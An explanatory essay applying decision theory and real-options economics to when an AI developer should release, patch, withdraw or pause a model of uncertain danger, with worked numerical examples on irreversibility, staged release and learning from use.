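# When to release, patch or pause an AI system whose danger is uncertain

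## The decision and its parts

A developer that has trained an AI model must decide when to release it, when to patch or withdraw it, and whether to continue building a stronger one. A regulator with power over the developer faces the same choices indirectly. Neither knows how dangerous the model is, and waiting to find out delays any benefits it could bring. Economists, statisticians and engineers have studied similar decisions about natural resources, ageing machines and telephone software for about half a century. In the last few years, some of them have applied the same mathematics to AI.

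The simplest version of the decision has one developer and one finished model, which is either safe or dangerous. Whether the model is safe or dangerous is called its *latent risk state*, "latent" because the developer cannot observe it directly and has to infer it from evidence such as test results and user reports. Mathematical treatments differ on who is uncertain about this state. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) studies a firm that can observe the state of its own technology while the public cannot, which makes the problem as much about disclosure as about timing.

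### Four actions

The developer can release the model, patch it, withdraw it or pause. Each action changes one or more of exposure (how many people and systems the model can reach), information (what the developer learns about the latent risk state) and the danger itself. Pausing has two rows in the table because it comes in two forms.

| Action | Exposure | Information | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
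| Release | Rises | Real use brings evidence that lab tests cannot | No change from the act itself |
| Patch | No change | Little | Falls, if the patch works |
| Withdraw | Falls, to nothing if every copy comes back | Evidence from use dries up | No change |
| Pause deployment | Stops growing | Comes from tests and existing users only | No change |
| Pause development | No change for models already out | Depends on how researchers use the time | No stronger model arrives; research may make the next one safer |

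A *patch* is a cheap and easily reversed correction, such as a new filter on a model's outputs. A *rebuild*, which Buhai calls a "pivot", is costly and hard to reverse, such as a new base model. Patches, rebuilds and withdrawals all carry a *reset cost*, the fixed cost of returning a system to a safer state. The developer pays it once per correction, whatever the size of the improvement. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) uses its title phrase for the whole range of measures on a released model, up to emergency shutdown.

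All of them depend on the developer still controlling the model. Publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) lets anyone copy and run the model. This is an *irreversible release*, one that nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or harm.

### Belief and evidence

The developer's *belief* is the probability it gives to the model being dangerous. Bayes' rule fixes how evidence should move it. Suppose the belief starts at 8 percent, and the developer has a test that catches 75 percent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. Picture 1,000 models like this one. Eighty are dangerous, and the test catches 60 of them. The other 20 pass, along with all 920 safe ones. A developer whose model has passed is therefore holding one of 940 models, 20 of them dangerous, and its belief should be about 2.1 percent. With p for the starting belief (the "prior") and d for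 the detection rate:

P(dangerous, given a pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)] = 0.02 / 0.94 ≈ 0.021

A fail would have raised the belief to 100 percent, since this test has no false alarms. The chance of a fail was 6 percent. The average of the beliefs after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the chance of each result, is 8 percent, the same as before the test. It has to be the same because the test doesn't change the model. Testing is useful because the developer can act differently after a pass than after a fail.

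It is harder to say where the 8 percent comes from. NIST, the US standards institute, points out in a report on statistical methods for software testing that an unscrupulous tester could choose a prior so lopsided that no feasible amount of data would overturn it. NIST attributes this to dishonesty, which no testing protocol is secure against. With AI, the problem arises even among sincere experts, because they start from very different priors.

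Repeating the test helps less if it misses the same dangerous models each time. A second, independent test of the same quality would leave 5 dangerous models among 925, or about 0.5 percent. But the 20 that passed the first test may have something in common, such as a kind of misbehaviour that the test never provokes. They would then pass again, and the second test would add no information. In a passage that NIST quotes, the computer scientist David Parnas and his colleagues wrote that testing software can reveal bugs but, outside toy problems, cannot practically establish that none remain.

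### Hazard and probability

A belief about a system's danger doesn't specify when a catastrophe might happen, so modellers use the *hazard rate*, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the *cumulative hazard*, H, and the probability of a catastrophe within that period is 1 − e^(−H). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's model of how to pace frontier AI, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, so the probability of a catastrophe that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

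The answer is less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once, so December's hazard applies only if none has happened before then. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, express this as an equation in which the probability of having survived falls at a rate equal to the hazard rate times that probability. The solution is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard.

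The correction makes little difference unless the hazard is high. Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over a fast run to very advanced AI, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, whereas halving the probability directly would give 37.5 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard stays finite, so a hazard that settles at any constant level above zero eventually ends in catastrophe.

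The chance that a release causes a catastrophe is the developer's belief that the model is dangerous multiplied by the chance that a dangerous model causes one. Suppose a dangerous model has a hazard of 0.01 a month and a safe one has none. A developer that releases a model it believes is 2.1 percent likely to be dangerous accepts a chance of about 0.24 percent that the model causes a catastrophe in its first year. If the year passes without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule lowers the belief only to 1.9 percent, because most dangerous models would also cause none in their first year.

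### State hazard and step hazard

*State hazard* comes from having a system of a given capability in existence, and it grows with the time spent at that level. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a more capable system, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how much time passes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and illustrates state risk with asteroids. Without any defence, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can happen.

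Suppose a developer moving from one model to the next faces a step hazard of 0.24 for the whole move and a state hazard of 0.01 a month along the way (both numbers are invented). If the move takes six months, the cumulative hazard is 0.24 plus 0.06, or 0.30. If the developer stretches it to twelve, the step hazard is still 0.24 but the state hazard adds up to 0.12, so the total rises to 0.36.

This depends on an assumption about how hazard varies with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the hazard of progress as its speed, raised to a power ζ, times a factor for the level reached. Gan assumes that ζ equals 1. In that case, going half as fast halves the monthly hazard but doubles the number of months, so the total hazard doesn't depend on speed. When ζ is above 1, experiments run side by side are riskier than the same experiments run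 in sequence, and going slowly reduces the hazard of the step. Which value suits AI is an empirical question. A value above 1 is plausible because a hurried lab has less time to learn from one training run before it begins the next, but this argument doesn't establish it.

### Two kinds of pause

A pause in deployment stops a model from reaching more people, but training of the next model can continue, and step hazard continues to accrue with it. The developer's own staff may also still be using the withheld model. A pause in development prevents stronger models from arriving, so step hazard is zero while the pause lasts, but the models already in use remain in use and continue to carry state hazard.

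Written policies do not always distinguish between delaying a release and pausing development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' own safety rules, separately scores whether a developer commits to pausing development when safeguards fall short. One framework scored 10 percent on this criterion because it required a review before external deployment but, according to the assessment, made no clear commitment to pause development.

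"Pause in development" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify how the lab will use the computing power that the pause frees. Gan distinguishes a pause in which all the computing power serves customers from one in which the share previously used for capability research moves to safety research. In the first kind, the lab learns nothing more about safety during the pause.

### Fixed, changing and reducible danger

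Arguments about delay often fail to distinguish three situations that call for different treatment. In the simplest, the danger is fixed but unknown, and only the developer's knowledge changes. A test result from March is still valid in September, and delay is worth exactly as much as the evidence gathered during it. The 8 percent example fits this case.

A model's danger can also change after release, as users discover new things to do with it and other companies connect it to tools that its developer never tested. O'Brien and colleagues start from the problem that some catastrophic risks may emerge only after deployment. Earlier evidence therefore becomes less reliable over time, and a developer that learns nothing new for six months should be less sure of its model than it was at the start. Software testing has the same problem. In *When to stop testing for large software systems with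 changing code*, Dalal and McIntosh (1994) wrote that testing methods commonly assume the code doesn't change during testing, and that this assumption is usually unwarranted.

Research can also reduce some of the danger, but a delay helps here only if somebody does the research. Gan treats safety research as building a stock of knowledge that scales down the hazard of every later model, and measures the stock so that each addition of ln 2 (about 0.69) halves the hazard. *Safety productivity* is how much a month of such research reduces later hazard. Gan's whole analysis depends on this number, but he admits that nobody has measured it in those units. If it is high, a delay can be worthwhile even when no new evidence about the present model comes in.

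### From beliefs to a rule for acting

To choose a date based on its beliefs and the hazards, the developer has to weigh gains and losses that occur at different times. The *discount rate* is the rate at which later benefits and harms lose weight relative to present ones. At 5 percent a year, a benefit of 100 next year counts for about 95 today. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for the value of the future, discounting and the risk of catastrophe are both multipliers, so a hazard of 0.01 a month reduces the weight of next year's benefits exactly as much as a discount rate of 12 percent a year would. The justifications differ, because a hazard reflects the chance that next year's benefits never arrive, while a discount rate may reflect only impatience.

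The answer is usually a *threshold rule*, a policy that acts as soon as a belief or some other tracked quantity crosses a fixed value. If the belief summarizes all the relevant past evidence, the best action depends only on the belief, and the case for stepping in gets stronger as the belief in danger rises. The threshold is the point where stepping in and not stepping in are equally good. With a release threshold of 3 percent, the developer in the example holds the model back when the belief in danger is 8 percent and releases it when the belief falls to 2.1 percent after the pass.

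The threshold for intervening depends on costs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this to AI agents in finance, dividing the range of beliefs into a region where the agent runs freely and one where its controller steps in. The border between them depends on the relative costs of a human review, a rollback and a slowdown. NIST's cruder rule for software is to stop testing at the first failure, or once the tester can be 95 percent confident that the product passes more than 98 percent of tests. By an exact calculation, reaching that confidence takes about 150 passes in a row.

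### Where the tools came from

Most of these ideas come from four older fields. Economists studying investment asked when a firm should commit to a factory it cannot resell. They found that waiting has an option value, which is the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known. Buhai cites Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 treatment as one of his starting points. Environmental economists modelled catastrophes whose probability depends on something a planner controls, such as accumulated pollution. Gan traces his hazard rate to that work, which goes back to Cropper in 1976.

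In a problem from operations research, the owner of an ageing machine must decide how much to spend on upkeep and when to get rid of it without knowing when it will break. *Timing Risk* (Cottle Hunt and Caliendo, 2022), a guide to decisions about events of unknown date, cites Kamien and Schwartz (1971) from that field. Its method is to work backwards: the analyst first finds the best course after the event, for every date on which it could happen, and then uses those answers to choose the best course before it.

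The most closely related decision is when to release software. In 1974 Norman Starr solved the problem of when a proofreader paid by the hour should stop looking for errors. S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows applied the idea to software in 1988. Their later summary, *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), lists lost business among the drawbacks of testing, and unhappy customers and the repair of an unknown number of faults among the drawbacks of release.

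Their rule compares the cost of another day of testing with the expected savings. Testing costs f a day, and finding a bug before release saves c, the extra cost of fixing it afterwards. If each remaining bug has a chance μ of turning up on a given day, another day of testing saves c × μ × (bugs remaining) on average. Testing is worthwhile while this exceeds f, so the team should ship once the expected number of remaining bugs falls to f/(cμ). Nobody knows how many remain, but the team can estimate the number from the pace of discovery. If testers have found k bugs by day t, about k/(e^(μt) − 1) are left.

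*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a statistician's note that borrows the 1988 paper's title, applies the rule to simulated data. With μ at about 0.019 and a day of testing costing as much as five late bugs, the rule stops the tests after 82 days. By then the testers have found 989 bugs and should expect 261 more. The simulation contained 1,250, so the estimate was almost exactly right. If a late bug costs as much as a day of testing, the number of bugs that can remain at release drops to about 52, and the same formula gives a release date near day 165.

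The example makes the method look better than it is, because the simulated bugs fit the rule's assumptions. Starr had assumed a known number of errors, all equally easy to find, and corrections that introduce no new ones. Dalal and Mallows relaxed much of this, though NIST doubted that the extended version would save testers much in practice. A more basic difficulty for AI is that the rule allows a product to ship with 261 expected faults because each can be repaired later at a price, c. There may be no price at which a catastrophe can be repaired, and once a developer has published a model's weights, later repair may not be possible either.

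## Releasing something that cannot be withdrawn

A developer should sometimes hold back a model if its release can't be undone, even when releasing it would do more good than harm on average. Economists explained why in the 1970s, in work on land use.

### Wild land and a forest near Paris

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who must decide how much of a tract of wild land to develop now and how much to leave for later. Development is permanent. The planner doesn't yet know how much people will value the land in its wild state, but will know more before deciding about the rest. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn should add an extra value, which they called the quasi-option value, to the average benefit of preserving the land.

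The advantage of waiting comes from the order of events. A planner who has kept the land wild can build next year only if the news favours building, while a planner who has already built cannot act on the news. If both simply compare the average value of wild land with the value of building, they treat the decision as if it had to be settled today and leave out the first planner's advantage. This advantage does not depend on a dislike of risk, because the planner in the model is *risk-neutral*, meaning that only average outcomes matter.

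Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion by considering a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

Both arguments depend on information arriving later. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that in Arrow and Fisher's set-up this information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. He called this "independent learning".

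### The investment threshold

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to company investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). CGO's *Regulatory real options*, an essay that extends their theory to regulation, quotes their three conditions: the investor cannot recover the whole cost after changing their mind, the future rewards are uncertain, and the investor has some freedom to postpone.

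Suppose a project costs I and would be worth V if the firm invested today, and V moves up and down at random as markets change. The textbook rule is to invest as soon as V exceeds I. Dixit and Pindyck's rule is to invest only when V reaches a higher value, V*:

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

Here β is a number above 1 that depends on the discount rate, the income the firm gives up by waiting and the volatility of V. When the discount rate r equals the rate at which a finished project would pay income, β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²), where σ is the yearly volatility. At r = 4 percent and σ = 20 percent, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If σ is 40 percent instead, the firm should wait until the project is worth about 3.7 times its cost.

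The formula follows from two conditions. While the firm waits, its right to invest is worth A × V^β, where A is an unknown constant. At the threshold, this must equal what the firm gets by investing, V* − I, or the firm would lose value by switching. The two values must also rise at the same rate at that point, or investing slightly earlier or later would be better. This second condition makes β × A × V*^(β−1) equal to 1, so the option is worth V*/β at the threshold. Setting V*/β equal to V* − I gives the formula. Buhai applies this method to AI product releases to explain why long quiet spells alternate with bursts of patches.

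Publishing a model's weights meets all three conditions. But the multiple of two doesn't apply here, because it assumes a value that drifts continuously with the market. A finished model's danger may not change at all, and the developer's belief about it jumps when a test result comes in.

### A worked example

This example again uses the model with an 8 percent chance of being dangerous and the test that catches 75 percent of dangerous models without false alarms. The payoffs are invented. Once released, a safe model yields 10 a period and a dangerous one costs 100 a period. The test result arrives next period whether or not the developer has released the model. The discount factor, B, is 0.9, so a gain of 10 next period counts for 9 today. Withdrawing a released model costs K, the reset cost.

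The example assumes that the payoffs include harm to other people, so the developer chooses as a conscientious regulator would. It also assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, the danger is fixed, only one test is coming, and no rival is about to release something similar. Finally, it assumes that the losses don't reveal a dangerous model before the test does. A loss of exactly 100 every period would probably reveal one, so the 100 is better read as an average, such as a 1-in-1,000 chance each period of losing 100,000.

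Suppose first that nobody can withdraw the model. If p is the developer's belief that the model is dangerous, a release has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, per period. When p is 8 percent, this is 1.2. A gain of 1 every period forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − B), or 10, so the release has a total expected value of 12. Since this is positive, a developer that had to choose now or never should go ahead.

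A developer that waits gets nothing this period. Next period the model has a 6 percent chance of failing the test, in which case the developer keeps it back and gets nothing. It has a 94 percent chance of passing, which lowers the belief that it is dangerous to about 2.1 percent and makes a release worth 76.6. The expected value is 72, or 64.8 after discounting. Releasing now is worth 12, less than a fifth of the value of waiting one period, so it is premature.

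Delay itself causes a loss. A developer that waited a period and then released the model without looking at the result would have 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is 1.2 less than from releasing at once. Acting on the result adds 54, the *option value of waiting*, which corresponds to Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck usually compare holding the option with investing now, which gives the net figure, 52.8. Fisher (1997) took up the relation between the two concepts in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, after Dixit and Pindyck had raised the question in their book.

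If the developer can withdraw the model at a cost K, the comparison between releasing now and waiting one period has three parts.

1. This period, releasing brings 10 − 110p and waiting brings nothing.
2. If the model passes next period, the developer that released keeps it out and the developer that waited releases it. From then on they are in the same position, so this branch cancels. (It requires that a release be worthwhile after a pass, which is true for any starting belief below about 29 percent.)
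3. If the model fails, which happens with probability p × d (d being the detection rate), the developer that released pays K and the one that waited pays nothing. Seen from today, the difference is B × p × d × K.

Releasing now is therefore better when 10 − 110p is greater than BpdK, or

p < 10 / (110 + BdK)

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the general principle that one should invest only when the loss from deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here the loss from deferring is 10 − 110p and the value of the information is BpdK. Only the bad result contributes to that value, because both developers act the same way after a pass.

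Leaving a dangerous model in use costs 100/(1 − B), which is 1,000 when B is 0.9. No developer would pay more than that to withdraw it, so once K, the cost of withdrawal, reaches 1,000, withdrawing the model saves nothing and the release is in effect irreversible. When B is 0.99, this limit is 10,000.

| Cost of withdrawal, K | Release now if belief is below (B = 0.9) | Release now if belief is below (B = 0.99) |
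|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 200 | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% (irreversible) | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% (irreversible) | 0.13% (irreversible) |

If withdrawal is free, the cutoff is the break-even belief, however good the test is. Similarly, *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* finds that uncertainty doesn't affect when a firm invests in something like a factory if it can reverse the investment. As K rises, the developer needs a larger margin of benefit over harm. At the cutoff, the expected benefit in a period is 1 + BdK/100 times the expected harm. That multiple is 2.35 at K = 200, not far from Dixit and Pindyck's 2. For an irreversible release, it is 7.75 at the lower discount factor and about 75 at the higher one.

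The discount factor matters much less than the last row suggests, since the two columns are close for any given K. The higher discount factor lowers the irreversible cutoff tenfold because it gives more weight to permanent harm, but few software mistakes cause permanent harm. If defences catch up and the harm stops after ten periods, the total discounted loss from a dangerous release is about 956 even at B = 0.99, and the cutoff returns to 1.2 percent. A regulator who wants to defend a cutoff near one in a thousand therefore has to argue both that the harm would persist and that future people count. The second is an ethical question about the discount rate.

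### How far a release can be undone

K can differ for the same model depending on how it is released. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four options: controlled access through the developer's servers, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Under controlled access, the provider can monitor use and withdraw the model, so K consists mostly of lost revenue and disruption to users. Even a fairly small K can justify waiting. At a belief of 8 percent, the developer in the example should release immediately only if K is below about 22, roughly what a safe model earns in two periods.

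K, the cost of withdrawal, also grows after launch. Few customers depend on a hosted model in its first week. A year later, some have built products on it and dropped their previous supplier, so withdrawing the model would break those products. The formula uses the cost on the day the test result arrives, which a developer can underestimate by considering only how easy it would be to switch off a server at launch. Keeping an older model available as a fallback would hold the cost down.

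Hosted access can also leave copies behind. Commey's list of ways around a restriction includes theft of the weights and distillation, which means training another model on the hosted model's answers. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a copy escapes in the first period after release and that withdrawal then achieves nothing. Even if withdrawal causes no other loss, the developer now loses 100 on average when a test fails, and the cutoff falls from 9.1 to 5.6 percent. At B = 0.99, it falls to 1.2 percent. This reduction applies only to escapes that the release makes more likely. Waiting does not protect against thieves who take the weights of an unreleased model.

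With published weights, K is at its maximum, and p may be higher too. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* lists several risks of open weights: safeguards can be removed, misuse is hard to monitor, and later improvements by others may give a model abilities it didn't show in its safety tests. For open weights, p therefore has to cover anything other people could turn the model into. A developer could reasonably put p at 2 percent for its hosted model and 6 percent for the same model with its weights published.

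This gives some support to graded rules. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* proposes a tiered approach to open weights that bases each decision on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. In the worked example, passing one test lowers the belief that the system is dangerous from 8 to 2.1 percent. That is low enough for a hosted release with K at 200, but too high for publishing the weights if another independent test of the same quality is due next period. Passing a second test lowers the belief to about 0.5 percent, which is below the 1.3 percent cutoff for an irreversible release.

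Commey accounts for irreversibility by subtracting a one-time loss, whose size is an input, from the value of any policy that releases weights irreversibly. The worked example has no such deduction, and irreversibility lowers a policy's value there only because a test result may arrive that the developer can no longer act on. A fixed deduction is easier to apply, but it would penalize a model with no further tests ahead as heavily as one whose most informative test is a month away. It makes sense for losses that the developer's later choices wouldn't affect. Using both methods risks counting the same loss twice.

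### Whether learning justifies caution

In the worked example, a better test always strengthens the case for waiting. If the test caught only 25 percent of dangerous models, the cutoff for an irreversible release would be 3.0 percent instead of 1.3 percent. In general, though, expecting to learn more soon is not always a reason to do less now, a question economists have disputed for more than forty years.

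The example's result depends on three assumptions: release is all or nothing, gains and losses add up, and the developer's choice today affects tomorrow only through the loss from withdrawing the system. Larry Epstein (1980) gave a condition that covers other cases. The prospect of better information lowers the best level of a risky activity today if, averaged over everything the news might be, an extra unit of that activity will look more regrettable after the news than it does under today's belief. It raises the best level if the extra unit will look less regrettable on average.

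*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a society consuming a good that may be toxic. The damage comes later and depends on accumulated consumption, and researchers report on the toxicity in the meantime. Better research has two opposite effects on current consumption. It lets society fit its later consumption to the true danger, which makes society better off on average and gives it less reason to cut back now. But it also makes later consumption vary more with the findings, and a society that saves against uncertainty responds by cutting back now.

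The balance depends on the shape of the function v that turns consumption into welfare. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′. *Prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly someone saves under uncertainty. Gollier and colleagues found that better information justifies consuming less now only if P is larger than 2A. When the danger has two possible levels, as with a model that is either safe or dangerous, this condition is also sufficient.

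The utility functions economists use most have constant relative risk aversion γ. For these, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x at consumption x, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. The evidence doesn't settle whether γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and explaining why shares have returned so much more than bonds would require a value of about 30.

In their simulations at γ = 0.5, early consumption fell from 10 with no information to 4 with the best information they considered. It fell below 2 when society was also constrained from removing the toxic stock faster than it decays. At γ = 1, better information reduced early consumption if this constraint was tight enough to bind and had no effect without the constraint. At γ = 2, better information increased early consumption without the constraint, but with it could increase or reduce early consumption, depending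 on how good the information already was.

Irreversibility can also work against caution. Charles Kolstad (1996) studied pollution controls that society cannot scrap once it has paid for them. As Gollier and colleagues describe his model, the prospect of learning more is a reason against adopting controls early, because they may turn out to be unnecessary.

Specialists still disagree about how widely Arrow, Fisher and Henry's conclusion holds beyond the cases they studied. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than people generally recognize, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Gollier and Treich accept the irreversibility effect but conclude that "preserve flexibility" has a weak economic basis as a general prescription, because other effects interfere. These positions are closer than they sound, because in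 the standard functions, unwillingness to shift consumption between periods is the same as a high γ, and Gollier and colleagues also found problems with the effect when γ is high.

The argument is strongest when applied to publishing an AI model's weights, which is close to all or nothing. Hosted access can be given to more or fewer people, and if harm accumulates with use, it resembles the toxic good more than the wild land. A developer that expects a decisive test result in three months might defensibly serve more users until then, because it can cut back sharply if the result is bad. Whether it should depends on how it weighs an uncertain future, which a general appeal to precaution doesn't settle. None of this makes a dangerous model acceptable, since the dispute is only about whether the prospect of learning adds to the case against it.

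### What waiting loses

We need to define "irreversible" before using it to argue for one side. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. A month without a useful model, for example, cannot be recovered. The worked example already counts that loss as the 10 that a safe model would have earned, but it leaves out the lasting consequences of delay, such as a patient dying before a treatment arrives.

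If holding back a safe model for one period permanently forfeits a further 50, the cutoff becomes (10 + 50)/(110 + 50 + BdK), and for an irreversible release at B = 0.9 it rises from 1.3 to 7.2 percent. A permanent loss from waiting can therefore undo most of the effect of a permanent loss from releasing. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) weighs climate policy in a similar way, with irreversible environmental damage set against irreversible spending on excessive caution. CGO's essay makes a related point about regulators. Governments rarely repeal rules, so a rule against release can be as hard to take back as some releases.

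The size of the lasting losses depends on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open weights let groups with fewer resources study and adapt systems they could not afford to train, and that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk being excluded. It adds that these benefits may outweigh the extra risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous.

Security is a harder case because a delay may also hold up people who would use the model for defence. Commey's baseline assumes, without measurements, that under restriction a sophisticated attacker needs about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute and a typical defender about 1.43 years. After one year, 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so an immediate release would have added more to the defenders' capabilities than to the attackers'.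 Commey warns that this doesn't show release to be better, since opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes and would gain nearly the full capability. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of coming second to a competitor also reduces the value of waiting.

Finally, the option to wait is worth nothing if no information is coming. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. With d at zero, the cutoff in the worked example is 9.1 percent whatever withdrawal costs, and a developer at 8 percent loses 1.2 by waiting. Once the model has passed its only test, each further period of waiting costs about 7.7. So "we don't know enough yet" is a reason to delay only if somebody can say which evidence is due, when it will arrive and what result would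 change the decision. The developer can often arrange such evidence. At 8 percent, facing an irreversible release, it should be willing to pay up to 52.8 for the test, on top of the cost of the delay.

Some evidence can be gathered only by releasing a model, and in such cases the argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry can fail altogether. Charlier showed this in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* for a decision-maker who can learn only by making the irreversible commitment, using the release of genetically modified organisms as his example.

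## Staged release and two ways of learning

A developer can learn about a model's danger in two ways. In *learning by waiting*, evidence may accumulate over time, whether or not the public has the model. In *learning by deploying*, the danger may become visible only when people use the model. Waiting exposes nobody but delays the benefits, and it is useless if all the evidence comes from use. Deploying exposes people to the danger the developer is trying to measure.

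A *staged release* is a compromise in which the developer gives the model to a small group, watches what happens and decides again before each expansion. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected deployers on hosted access, so that any flaw discovered will have done less harm. Customers have a similar choice. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of firms adopting AI, uncertainty can justify either waiting or paying for a small pilot, because a firm can learn how the technology works in its own business only by running a pilot.

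How fast the stages should grow depends on where the evidence comes from. Economists who assumed different sources have reached nearly opposite recommendations.

### When evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may prove disastrous. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster occurs at random, at an average rate of λ a year. Its timing doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched, so each year without a disaster lowers the belief in danger by the same amount whether adoption is wide or narrow.

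Harm is partly reversible. When the disaster strikes, sectors try to return to the old technology, but each one that has switched has a probability η of being stuck with the new one. With p for the belief in danger and r for the discount rate, a sector should switch once

N − O > p × λ × η × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1) × N/(r − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output under the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and D is the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of N. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance of being caught this year, multiplied by the total value the sector would then lose. This version of the formula applies when the new technology suits all sectors equally well.

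Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent probability that a disaster is coming. They assume that, if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, that half the sectors would then be unable to return to the old technology, and that damages range from one to five times output. Twenty years without a disaster lower the probability only to 8.4 percent. With a discount rate of 4 percent and an old technology that grows at 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

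So the more promising technology should take longer to reach everyone, because damage grows with the technology's capability and continues forever in a stuck sector. Total damage is the first year's damage divided by r − g_N, which makes it 71 times the first year's damage at 2.6 percent growth and 500 times at 3.8 percent. The faster technology should still start earlier. By the formula, its first sectors should switch in about year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower one, but the slower one overtakes it in adoption around year 22.

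This result reverses if the discount rate is 5 percent instead of 4. The same formula then gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth speeds up adoption when damages are smaller than the technology's output. The general case for gradual adoption is more robust, but it assumes that society learns without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread. In their conclusion, they concede that early adoption may itself teach something, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to later work.

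### When evidence comes from use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) reversed that assumption. In the first of his model's two periods, a planner chooses what share of the possible uses of AI to allow. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the harm appears before the second period equals that share. Gans separately analyzes the cases where the planner can fully reverse adoption and where it cannot reverse it at all.

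The payoffs from the earlier worked example (a gain of 10 or a loss of 100 a period, with a discount factor of 0.9) fit this model. Without learning, the break-even belief is again 9.1 percent. Now suppose the developer can reverse the release and gives the model to everyone. It expects 10 − 110p in the first period. In the second, it withdraws a dangerous model and keeps a safe one, which is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − p) today. The sum, 19 − 119p, is positive for any belief below 16.0 percent. (The cutoff formula in Gans's January 2024 manuscript gives 18.8 percent, but it doesn't follow from the payoffs he states.) A developer with a belief of 12 percent should therefore release the model despite an expected loss in the first period, because use is the only way to find out whether the model is safe.

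If the release is irreversible, everyone who has the model keeps it. Learning then adds

0.9 × p × 100 × x(1 − x)

to the value of releasing to a share x of users. The x is the chance that a dangerous model shows itself, and 1 − x is the share of users whom the developer can still protect when it does. Their product is largest at one half. Adding the ordinary gain or loss from the release gives a best share of ½ + (10 − 110p)/(180p). At a belief of 8 percent that is 58 percent of users, where a developer that expected to learn nothing would release to everyone. At 10 percent it is 44 percent, where the same developer would release to nobody. Below 5 percent everyone should get the model, and above about 10.7 percent nobody should.

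The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the first-period release, compared with expecting no evidence at all.

| Source of evidence | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No change | Smaller if the belief favours release, otherwise no change |
| Use | Stronger case for release | Smaller if the belief favours release, larger if the belief is slightly too high |

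In Gans's model, learning from real use removes the reason to delay a release only if the release is reversible. If it is irreversible, an optimistic planner still has reason to hold back. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of the article, leaves out this condition and claims that learning from real use reverses the precautionary argument and leaves no reason to delay.

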